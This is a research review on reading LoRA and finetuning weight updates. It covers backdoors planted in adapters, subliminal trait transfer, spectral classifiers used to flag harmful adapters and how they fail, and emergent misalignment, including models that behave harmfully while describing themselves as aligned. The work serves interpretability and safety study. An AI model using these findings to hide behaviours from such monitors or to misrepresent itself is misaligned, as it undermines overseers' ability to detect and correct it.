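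The gap in circuit size probably overstates how widely ordinary LoRA spreads a behaviour. An ordinary adapter's row-column pairs are partly arbitrary, as Masiak and colleagues point out, so a behaviour that occupies one direction can appear to involve all 64 pairs. Counting singular directions instead would have been fairer. Still, the result shows that TopKLoRA's latents, unlike an ordinary adapter's raw factors, are useful units for removing a behaviour.

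Masiak and colleagues also planted backdoors in known places by letting the triggered examples update only certain latents. When they reserved an eighth of the latents for this, a median of 98% of the recovered circuit lay inside the reserved set. Keeping only the full reserved set reproduced the backdoor in just 2 of 11 models, but keeping only a few dozen latents from it was enough in all 11. Some of the reserved latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing.

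The circuits also aren't the only sets of latents that can produce the behaviour. In single-layer adapters, searching the latents in random order gave sets that shared only a small core with the original circuit, and the median size of a working circuit rose from 22% of the adapter to 61%. The search also requires knowing the trigger. Masiak and colleagues showed that the latents can be removed cleanly, but they did not interpret individual latents or test whether people can.

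It is also unclear how much sparsity reduces performance, if at all. Masiak and colleagues present the method as preserving performance, but they don't directly compare instruction-following between sparse and ordinary adapters. The percentages in the table measure only the effect of removing a circuit. Gemma-2-2B with sparse adapters in every layer scored 3.44 out of 5, compared with 1.02 for the base model, so a sparse adapter can learn the task, though an ordinary one might have learned it better.

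### Naming new directions with an old dictionary

Training an SAE for each adapter takes work, so it would be convenient to name an adapter's directions using the large dictionaries that already exist for some models. Prasanth K tried this on Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the base model. Prasanth K passed the activation drift of instruction-tuned LoRA adapters through these SAEs and measured the reconstruction error.

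The base model's SAEs had errors 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the drift itself, which is worse than the score of 1 an SAE would get by always returning zero. SAEs trained on the drift had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on new text, 46–86% lower. The drift therefore has regular structure that an SAE can learn but that the base model's SAEs don't capture when applied this way.

This doesn't establish that finetuning created new directions. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. For example, the constant b_dec helps reconstruct a typical activation, but it adds error when subtraction has already cancelled that typical activation out. A fairer test would reconstruct the finetuned and base activations separately and subtract the results, or search for a few dictionary directions that add up to the drift.

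The geometric evidence is no stronger. The cosine similarities were close to chance. Prasanth K also compared the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two dictionaries and found an average angle of about 74 degrees, close to the 77 degrees or so expected for two random subspaces of that size in 3,584 dimensions. Prasanth K treats this angle as confirmation that the dictionaries are separate, but two SAEs trained separately on the same base model might also match poorly, and the study doesn't include that comparison. The adapters were so weakly trained that they gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so the study couldn't check whether the new features affect behaviour.

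Naming directions with an old dictionary is risky because the dictionary always has a nearest entry, however poor the match. A direction's similarity to the entry needs to be well above the null baseline to justify the name, and the named directions together should account for much of what the update adds. If they don't, the update may contain something new, or the dictionary may be a poor fit.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) initializes an adapter with safety-related directions from an existing SAE dictionary. The adapter's directions therefore have names before training, but training may change what those directions are, and the accuracy of the names is limited by the quality of the dictionary.

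### Whether a readable adapter explains an ordinary finetune

The main objection to all these methods is that reading an adapter shows only how that adapter works, and an ordinary finetune with similar scores may work differently. Restricting an adapter can even produce behaviour that full finetuning doesn't. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model told to love some animal writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model finetuned on those numbers picks up the preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this depends on the rank of the student's adapter. Before finetuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as which animal it liked best. After finetuning on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, it did so in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32, 22% at rank 256 and 10% at rank 512. With full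 finetuning, the effect disappeared.

When the trait appeared at ranks below 64, the first singular direction of each update was enough to reproduce most of it. That direction is strong and has a real effect on the adapted model's behaviour, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that full finetuning on the same numbers also makes a model fond of wolves. The effect may not be exclusive to LoRA, though, since earlier work found it in models finetuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public.

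The objection loses most of its force if the readable adapter is the model that people actually use, which is what Masiak and colleagues have in mind. For a model that someone has already finetuned in the ordinary way, a readable adapter can learn to imitate it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They kept the finetuned model's attention layers, put back the base model's MLPs, and trained a sparse layer T beside each one so that

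MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_finetuned(x).

T has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the change in the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Training also required the combined model to match the finetuned model's activations and next-token probabilities, so reaching the same answers was not enough. The combined model wrote answers as long as the finetuned model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gain.

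A language model classified 8.6% of a sample of the features as specific to reasoning. Another 37% concerned technical content, and about 48% looked like ordinary language features. The researchers traced the use of "wait" in responses to 2.4% of all the features. Some of these promoted hesitation words, and others responded to formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing both kinds cut response length by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

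When they then suppressed the same features in the original finetuned model, its answers also became shorter and slightly less accurate. This is direct evidence that the adapter captured something the ordinary finetune uses. The match is only approximate, because subtracting the features at full strength made the model incoherent, so they had to use half strength. The method also leaves the changes to attention unexplained, since it copies those weights from the finetuned model.

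## How the training method shapes the update

LoRA and full finetuning can reach the same test score through weight updates with very different singular directions, and so can supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. The directions an analyst finds therefore depend on the training method as well as the training data.

### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth et al. (2024) compared the two methods by decomposing the whole finetuned matrix, W₁ = W₀ + ΔW, instead of ΔW alone. They took the ten strongest output directions of W₁ and measured the cosine similarity of each with every output direction of W₀. They called a direction an intruder dimension if its highest similarity fell below a chosen threshold, meaning that it was strong in the finetuned matrix but had no close counterpart in the original.

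This can happen even though W₀'s directions span the whole space, because a vector can be a mixture of many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's highest similarity to any single direction in a complete perpendicular set can be as low as 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

In Llama 2 7B, LoRA adapters of ranks up to 256 produced intruder dimensions, while full finetuning almost never did. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full finetuning. The two methods also had similar numbers of intruders across the spectrum after finetuning on code, possibly because code is so unlike ordinary text.

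The difference comes mainly from how concentrated the update is. Suppose W₀'s ten largest singular values lie between 5 and 10, and the squared singular values of ΔW sum to 144. If one direction accounts for the whole sum, its singular value is 12, which ranks above all of W₀'s. If 144 directions share the sum equally, each has a singular value of 1, far too small to enter the top ten.

LoRA's form encourages concentration. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix and η for the learning rate. The first step of plain gradient descent in full finetuning is −ηG, but in LoRA it is

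ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀,

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. The update can respond only to inputs along A₀'s few rows. Multiplying B by A then exaggerates any imbalance: if both have singular values of 3 and 1 along matching directions, the product has 9 and 1. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed A with equal singular values and trained only B, the number of strong intruders fell sharply.

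Higher learning rates also produced more intruders at similar accuracy, as did keeping the scaling constant α at 8 instead of raising it in proportion to the rank. The update's effective rank, which equals k when k directions are equally strong, was below 50 for a rank-768 adapter with α fixed, above 100 for the same adapter with α raised, and above 400 for full finetuning.

Intruder dimensions are linked to forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before finetuning. Across training runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.971 for RoBERTa, a small model used for classifying text, and 0.59 for Llama 2 7B. To test for causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the top intruder in each matrix. In their most favourable example, a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered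 accuracy by only 0.1%. In a rank-16 adapter, the same change removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. Scaling down a neighbouring direction inherited from the base model made forgetting worse.

Intruders cause some forgetting, but they can't be its main cause in general, because full finetuning produced almost no intruders and usually caused more forgetting than LoRA did. Full finetuning may still add new directions, since a new direction can come first in the SVD of ΔW yet still be too weak to reach the top ten singular vectors of W₁.

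### Subliminal learning across ranks

An adapter's rank can also determine whether a behaviour appears at all. In subliminal learning experiments by Nief and colleagues, student models picked up a preference for wolves from a teacher's lists of numbers at some ranks but not others. They also tested other animals, at ranks from 1 to 512, and generally repeated each experiment with six random seeds.

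The rank that best transferred a preference depended on the animal. Students of the teacher that preferred cats mentioned cats in 9.5% of answers before finetuning, 39% after finetuning at rank 8, and 1.4% after finetuning at rank 128. The preference for eagles was strongest at rank 64 or above. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed almost no subliminal learning.

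The effect also depended on the prompt. Students finetuned with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen, mentioned wolves in 50% of answers at rank 32 with that prompt and 13% without it. For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the "Qwen" tokens recovered most of the effect, while switching it on only at the other tokens removed the effect. The model's own name therefore triggered the fondness for an animal. An analyst who read only the output directions could find this fondness without learning what triggered it.

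The singular values would not have helped much either, because they did not drop sharply after the first singular direction, even at the low ranks where that direction alone was enough for most of the behaviour.

A result found only on adapters, including one about emergent misalignment, could therefore be specific to the rank used. Repeating it at several ranks and with full finetuning would show whether it comes from the data, although rank may not be the only thing that varies between adapters. Nief and colleagues list one learning rate and one scaling factor for all their adapters, and with those settings a higher-rank adapter also tends to change the weights more at each step.

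### A few strong directions and a long tail

Full finetuning changes every direction of a matrix at least slightly, so its updates are nearly always full rank. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared such updates with random matrices of the same shape. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B after finetuning on instructions:

| Measure | Finetuning update | Random matrix |
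|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97% | 99.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 54% | 72% |
| Stable rank, as a share of the maximum | 9.7% | 43.6% |
| Energy in the top direction | 4.2% | 0.6% |

The update looks like noise by the first measure but far from it by the last two, because it has a few strong directions and most of its energy is in a long tail of weaker ones.

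Altaf's controls suggest that the strong directions do not contain what the training was meant to teach. Finetuning on Wikipedia or Python code gave almost the same stable rank as finetuning on instructions. The most concentrated update came from Wikipedia text with its words in random order, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies.

Altaf also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. In a control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The control learned no preference, choosing correctly in 51% of new pairs, against 65% for the real run. But the top 16 output directions of the two updates had an overlap of 0.27, close to the 0.28 between two real runs with different seeds. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.02–0.04. The leading directions therefore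 mostly reflected the text and the training procedure, at least for this one small model and a fairly weak preference. If a leading direction resembles a concept, a control with shuffled labels would help to tell whether the model learned that concept or whether the direction only reflects training text that mentions it.

Two errors can also produce a plausible spectrum. The first is rounding, because developers usually store released weights in a 16-bit format that loses small changes. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the entries of ΔW were exactly zero, and only 3% of its directions were stronger than rounding error could produce. The second is subtracting the wrong base model. The main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the released supervised model, so the two evidently come from different training runs. Their difference still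 has a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the true update's 8.0%.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning produces updates of a different shape even when the adapter is the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on mathematics problems in eight Llama and Qwen models. They tracked the effective rank,

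exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the update's energy in direction i. Under reinforcement learning it fell during training at every learning rate. Under supervised finetuning it rose after about 25 steps at intermediate learning rates, which were also the ones that gave the best results in models that benefited from the training.

To find the cause, they moved from one method to the other in stages. Training on the model's own correct solutions instead of reference solutions made little difference. Subtracting the average reward for all answers to the same problem from each answer's reward produced the change. Suppose a model writes four answers and three are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75, so after subtraction the answers have weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. These weights sum to zero, so any part of the gradient that is the same for all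 four answers cancels out, leaving the part that differs between right and wrong answers.

At small learning rates, this subtraction also made the adapter's singular directions rotate much faster, so directions read from one checkpoint may not describe a later one. The output directions rotated more with the usual starting values, where B is zero, while the input directions rotated more when A started at zero instead. The directions an analyst reads in an adapter therefore depend partly on its starting values.

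Studies of full-sized weights also find that reinforcement learning leaves a distinctive update. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the top direction accounts for more of the update in reinforcement learning than in other methods. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the base matrix, while supervised finetuning targets them.

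The top direction may be enough for the skill being trained. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles and, every ten steps, replaced the accumulated update in each matrix with its top direction alone. They scaled that direction up to the size of the whole update, since the other directions held almost all the energy. Accuracy on test problems stayed close to that of ordinary training. This shows that the top direction is useful when amplified, but not that it accounts for most of the update's effect at its original strength.

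Ye and colleagues also conclude that the tail preserves safety and general knowledge, because scores on both usually fell when they kept only the top direction. In one reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score fell from 77.4 to 73.2. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model's starting point, scored 78.3 with no update. Losing the tail can't explain a score below that, so it seems more likely that the amplified direction lowered the score.

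A rank-one adapter trained on the same puzzles had an overall cosine similarity close to zero with the top direction of the full update, although their output directions were more similar than their input directions. So although LoRA and full finetuning score equally in reinforcement learning, they don't necessarily learn the same update.

### Size and importance in a model trained to write code

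*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) examined a case where the useful change has no compact form. 32-billion-parameter models were trained on programming problems with rewards of different strictness. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with short inputs, so slow programs could succeed, while the strictest required it to pass every test. On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs running out of time or memory but more wrong answers.

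Subtracting the weights of the loosely trained model from those of the strictly trained one gives the difference between two reinforcement learning runs, rather than between a finetuned model and its base. This difference acts as a single control for behaviour. Adding it to the strictly trained model's weights made correct programs 1.14 times faster on average, on problems that both models solved.

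Its change is much less concentrated in a few singular directions. The top 10 account for only 10–19% of each layer's change, and even the top 20% of directions account for less than 80%. The top 10 directions of a random square matrix 5,000 wide would hold about 0.8%, so the top directions again hold far more than they would by chance. But an analyst who reads only those 10 leaves at least 81% of the change unexamined.

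Many weak directions can together have a larger effect than a few strong ones. If each of the top 10 raises a score by 5 and each of 1,000 others raises it by 0.5, the top 10 contribute 50 and the others contribute 500. It is unclear whether this happens here, because Zheng and colleagues did not test a model with only the top directions. Some of the weak directions may also be unrelated to strictness, since two runs with the same reward would end at different weights.

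The weight change was spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63, with each holding close to 1/64, or 1.56%, of the total. In hybrid models that combined some layers from the strict model with the rest from the loose one, the first 16 layers and the last 16 had almost no effect on the balance between slow programs and wrong answers. Swapping layers 16 to 47 transferred the whole difference in behaviour, and layers 24 to 31 alone transferred about half. Nearly half of the weight change was therefore in layers that hardly affected the behaviour, and ranking layers by the size of their change would not have identified them.

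### Identifying the training objective

If the training method shapes an update so strongly, the update's spectrum might reveal the training objective. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with preregistered hypotheses and success criteria. Ten were healthy adapters from supervised finetuning on good responses. Fourteen came from DPO with the preferences reversed, eight to make the model less harmless and six to make it less helpful. Ten more came from writing steering vectors directly into the weights, and four were left over from a pilot study.

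Paul gave a simple classifier three kinds of features from each layer: the size of the update, the shape of its spectrum, and the cosine similarity of its output directions with those of an average healthy adapter. The similarity features had the most influence, with average coefficients 10 times those of the shape features and 30 times those of the size features. The classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from altered ones, and the two kinds of DPO adapter from each other.

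These tests were easier than they sound. They had only two to five adapters of each kind, and all the DPO runs used the same random seed and differed mainly in length, so a test adapter could be almost the same as a training adapter. The harmlessness and helpfulness data also contain different prompts, so the classifier may have detected the subject of the text instead of the reversed preference. Altaf's control with swapped answers makes this a serious possibility.

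Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests. Adapters trained against harmlessness complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Most of this correlation came from the gap between the two groups, which also differed in training method. The adapters trained against helpfulness also scored near the maximum, but they complied with only 15.3%. Among the adapters trained against harmlessness, update size predicted compliance almost perfectly, but size also rises with the number of training steps.

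The classifier failed completely on a different training method, rating every adapter made from steering vectors as healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering-vector adapters produced incoherent text, so they are a poor test of whether a monitor could recognise a working model trained in an unfamiliar way. The automatic safety judge was also unreliable on this text. It marked 99.4% of the responses as unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of a sample of 300 to be harmful.

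Paul also found that the adapters' output directions had cosine similarities of at most 0.098 with directions that separated the objectives in the model's activations. This is weak evidence about whether weights and activations agree, because the adapters changed only the query and value matrices, whose output directions lie in the attention heads, while the activation directions lie in the residual stream.

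### A shared effect from a flat spectrum

A ΔW with a flat spectrum can't be summarised by a few singular directions, but its effect on the activations can still be simple. In the high-rank updates of Gröger and colleagues, nearly all of what the update added was shared across inputs. The shared direction depends on the average activation, which can't be recovered from the SVD of ΔW.

After full finetuning or reinforcement learning, averaging the activation drift can therefore be more informative than listing singular vectors. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this for models finetuned on narrow data. It averages the drift within each prompt and then across prompts, and steers with the average to see whether it produces misaligned behaviour more broadly. The steering test is essential because even an untrained update can give a strong average direction. The method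 can also miss a behaviour that none of the prompts trigger.

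## Comparing an update with a persona direction

Steering with the average activation drift can show that finetuning changed a model's behaviour, but the drift is unlabelled. Researchers can try to label it, or an output direction of ΔW, by comparing it with a persona direction for a known trait. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment.

### The comparison step by step

A typical comparison has five steps:

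1. Extract the persona direction p as a difference of means between responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and scale it to length one.
2. Choose a layer and a set of tokens, and use them for both vectors.
3. Take a vector from the update. It can be an output direction of a matrix that writes to the residual stream, or the activation drift Δ averaged over a fixed set of prompts.
4. Calculate the signed projection, Δ·p, and the cosine similarity, (Δ·p)/‖Δ‖.
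5. Compare the cosine similarity with a null baseline.

Step 1 must use data that is not used elsewhere in the comparison, because a direction fitted to a set of activations will partly match those activations by construction. The analyst should make the choices in step 2 before seeing the results. If the analyst instead tries every layer and reports the best one, the baseline must account for the number of comparisons made.

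In step 3, an output direction can be computed without prompts, but its sign is arbitrary and later layers may transform what it adds. The drift has a definite sign and includes every change up to the chosen layer, but it only captures behaviour that the prompts trigger. In step 4, the projection measures how far the model moved along p, and the cosine measures how closely its overall movement aligned with p.

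### How high a similarity can get by chance

The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this baseline. Qwen2.5-32B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/√5,120 ≈ 0.014. If an analyst picks one output direction and one persona direction in advance and finds a similarity of 0.05, two random directions would have a similarity at least that far from zero only about once in 3,000 attempts.

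Analysts rarely test just one pair, though. The top 20 output directions from both writing matrices in each of 48 layers make 1,920 candidates. The largest of N random similarities, ignoring sign, is on average no more than

√(2 ln(2N)/d) = √(2 × 8.25/5,120) ≈ 0.057.

The actual average is about 0.05, and the best candidate exceeds 0.06 in about 3% of searches. So a search through random directions would typically find a similarity of 0.05, which looked convincing for a single pair.

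Testing ten persona directions instead of one would raise the average best match only to about 0.06, because the threshold grows slowly with the number of pairs. The calculation treats the candidates as independent, but Tian and colleagues found that leading output directions often resemble each other from layer to layer. This similarity reduces the effective number of candidates and lowers the threshold a little.

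### Why real activations raise the baseline

Real activations are much more alike than random directions. In UniAR, a model that handles both images and text, random pairs of text activations from the middle layers had an average similarity of 0.75. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports an average above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models, and subtracts a baseline measured separately for each model and layer.

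Most of this comes from the average that all of a model's activations share, which largely cancels out of persona directions and activation drift because both are differences. But activations also vary far more along some directions than others, and differences between them tend to lie along the directions that vary most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main axes of the activations, two independent random vectors with the same spread typically have a similarity of about

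√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ.

With 5,120 equal variances this is 0.014. If all the variance were spread equally over just 100 axes, it would be 0.1.

One remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If ordinary activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, whitening turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity falls to zero. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, compared misalignment directions extracted from two models, one trained on risky financial advice and the other on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Whitening reduced the similarity between the two directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

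Whitening can understate how similar two models are, because a trait they share may lie along a high-variance axis, and whitening shrinks everything along that axis. A raw similarity of 0.57 still needs a stricter baseline than 0.014.

### Emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by finetuning models on 6,000 answers to ordinary coding requests. The code had security holes that the answers didn't mention. After finetuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers were misogynistic, and others were about destroying humanity.

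Drake and Eberstadt used the same data to compare LoRA with full finetuning in Qwen2.5-32B. They sampled hundreds of answers to eight questions unrelated to code, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full finetuning. LoRA training on secure answers to the same training requests produced almost no misalignment.

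They then extracted a persona direction from misaligned and aligned responses, and compared it with the drift in late layers:

| Finetuning on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine of drift with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full finetuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The LoRA rows come from one training run per rank, so the 5.1% at rank 32 differs from the 3.4% in the main comparison. At rank 1, the drift had a length of about 88 and a projection of +15.1 on the persona direction, which gives a cosine of 0.17. Full finetuning had a projection of similar size but opposite sign (−16.1). Its drift was longer, at 154, so its cosine was only −0.10.

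Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a specialised mechanism for insecure code, so it reduces its training error by strengthening a persona direction that the model already has, which takes less capacity. Full finetuning has enough capacity to build the mechanism and doesn't need to rely on the persona direction. They found that shifting the original model's activations towards the persona direction reduced the error on insecure code, while shifting them in a random direction had almost no effect. However, the persona shift helped about 70% as much on secure code, so most of the benefit isn't specific to insecure code.

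The pattern may also be specific to this model and dataset. LoRA at the same ranks produced little misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Full finetuning isn't safe in general, since about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned after full finetuning on bad medical advice.

The LoRA cosines also compare things that are not fully independent, because the misaligned responses that defined the persona direction came from LoRA-finetuned models, including some in the comparison. Subtracting two averages from the same model cancels any constant shift in its activations, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

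### Control finetuning as a baseline

Every cosine in the table is well outside the range expected for a random pair, including the −0.10 for full finetuning on insecure code. But full finetuning on secure code gave nearly the same result, an average of −0.065 over four training seeds, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. The negative cosine is therefore not evidence that the insecure code pushed the model away from misalignment. With LoRA, the cosine did depend on the data, with +0.11 for insecure code and +0.001 for secure code.

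Drake and Eberstadt made the same check with a second direction, the instruction-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. Finetuning moved the instruction-tuned model back towards the base model. The drift had a cosine of −0.75 to −0.80 with this direction for all the data and methods they used, so more than half of the drift's squared length lay along this direction. This was easily the largest component they could name, but it was as large in the models that stayed aligned as in the one that became misaligned.

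They also tested whether the strongest parts of the full finetuning update had strengthened the persona direction and the weaker parts had cancelled the effect. They kept only the strongest singular directions of ΔW and measured the drift again. Its cosine with the persona direction was about −0.12 with one singular direction and −0.08 with 32, the same as for the whole update, so the strongest directions had not strengthened the persona direction.

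For the model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment returned gradually as the researchers restored more singular directions, up to 256, the most they tested. An analyst who compared only the top output direction with a persona direction would probably have missed most of what made this model misaligned.

Projecting the weight delta onto the persona direction gave mixed results. For LoRA on insecure code, the projection was 3.7 times the random baseline, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. For full finetuning on bad medical advice, it was 2.4 times the baseline, but the projection onto an unrelated sentiment direction was 2.0 times its own baseline. Drake and Eberstadt call this check inconclusive and rely on the activation drift, which separated the two directions much more clearly. In this case, comparing the weights without running the model would have given only a faint signal,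 even though the model misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers.

### What a small cosine establishes

A cosine of 0.17 means that the persona direction accounts for 0.17², or about 3%, of the squared length of the drift. The direction is therefore a poor description of the whole update, but the movement along it may still be enough to change behaviour. That depends on how far the model moves along p compared with the distance between its aligned and misaligned responses. If those responses were 15 units apart, the rank-one adapter's shift of 15.1 would cover the whole distance, however far the model moved in other directions.

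A small cosine that recurs across training seeds and is absent from control finetuning is good evidence that the data moved the model along p, but it isn't evidence that this movement caused the behaviour or that the label on p is the best name for what changed.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction with a similarly small cosine but a strong effect. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together, so each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the finetuned model. Ordinary crosscoders use most of their capacity for what the models share. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its features for differences and trains them to predict the finetuned activation minus the base one. A feature whose direction is much longer in the finetuned model may reflect something finetuning changed.

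The method found a feature that could steer the finetuned behaviour for each of the ten model organisms tested, compared with six for the best alternative crosscoder. As a null test, Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an identical copy, and every feature had almost equal lengths in both.

In models with emergent misalignment, adding the main feature's direction to the base model produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the finetuned model reduced them, but the effect was weaker. In a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, this feature had a similarity of only 0.171 with a persona vector for toxicity and 0.175 with one for refusal. These were still the highest values among about 18,000 features. Among that many random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions, the highest similarity would be about 0.07, so the match is probably not due to chance.

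Earlier work found similarities of up to about 0.4. Kassem and colleagues suggest that their feature scores lower because it combines several harmful behaviours. But an equal mixture of perpendicular persona directions would need more than 30 directions to have a similarity as low as 0.17 with each, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The equally good match with refusal is also hard to explain, because refusing a harmful request is nearly the opposite of answering it in a toxic way. Perhaps both persona vectors partly represent harmful subject matter, and the feature matches that. The steering results are much better evidence of what the feature does than either similarity.

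### More than one persona direction

A poor match can also mean that the analyst chose the wrong persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a misalignment direction for each of four kinds of training data. After whitening, the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75–0.84, so noisy estimates can't explain the low values. "The misalignment persona" seems to be a set of loosely related directions.

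Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, examined a different split, between how a model behaves and how it describes itself. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on financial, medical or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, but when asked each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

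For each model, Weckauff and colleagues extracted a harm direction from its harmful and harmless answers, and a self-report direction from tests where it rated itself. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. The researchers suggest this is why a model can behave harmfully without describing itself as harmful.

The near-perpendicular directions may explain how a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour, but not why this happened in only three of the six models, because the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour. A single update can move a model along two perpendicular directions at once, as a shift of (1, 1, 0) does for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The two sets of activations also came from different tasks with different answer formats, which could have made the directions perpendicular for reasons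 unrelated to harm. An analyst who compares an update only with a harm direction shouldn't expect to learn how the model will describe itself.

Harm directions from different models were much more alike, with similarities of 0.65–0.81 among the three advice models that identified as misaligned. But these are raw similarities, and one of the pairs was trained on financial and extreme-sports advice, the same pairing for which Drake and Eberstadt's raw value of 0.57 almost vanished after whitening. A classifier trained to detect harmful answers in one model's activations worked better than chance on every other model, which is better evidence that the models represent harm in a similar way.

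### Adding and removing the direction

To test whether the persona direction can cause misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one finetuned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. Over three training seeds, 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. They left out a fourth seed because its model had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to define a direction. In a larger test on the base model, the persona direction produced 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, a random direction 18, and no steering 11. A direction for sentiment produced no more misaligned answers than no steering. The effect is small but seems specific to the persona direction.

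For the opposite test, they projected the direction out of a model's activations while it answered. They used the model trained on bad medical advice because it had plenty of misalignment to remove. Removing its own persona direction in the most effective layers reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction or the insecure-code models' persona direction had no such effect. Removing the model's own direction from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

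These tests show that the direction can produce some misalignment, and that one model depends on its own version of that direction for about half of its misaligned answers. They don't fully explain the LoRA result, because the removal test used a fully finetuned model trained on different data and neither test changed the LoRA update.

### Steering during training

Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while fully finetuning it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, the opposite of what one might expect. The result held for all three training seeds, and subtracting random directions of the same length gave a rate of 15–19%.

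The weight update probably compensates for the steering. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of 3 along the persona direction, and that steering subtracts 4. The update then has to produce a shift of 7 to reach the same result, and the full 7 remains once the steering stops. Earlier work on persona vectors used the same effect in reverse, adding a harmful direction during training so that the update needed to contribute less of it.

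This means the persona direction matters to how the model learns, but it also makes the results of steering towards that direction hard to interpret. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering towards the persona direction while training on code produced no more misalignment than steering towards a random one. They take this as evidence that pushing a model along a direction can't install the behaviour. But we would expect the same result from compensation, since training doesn't need to change the weights to produce a shift that steering already supplies.

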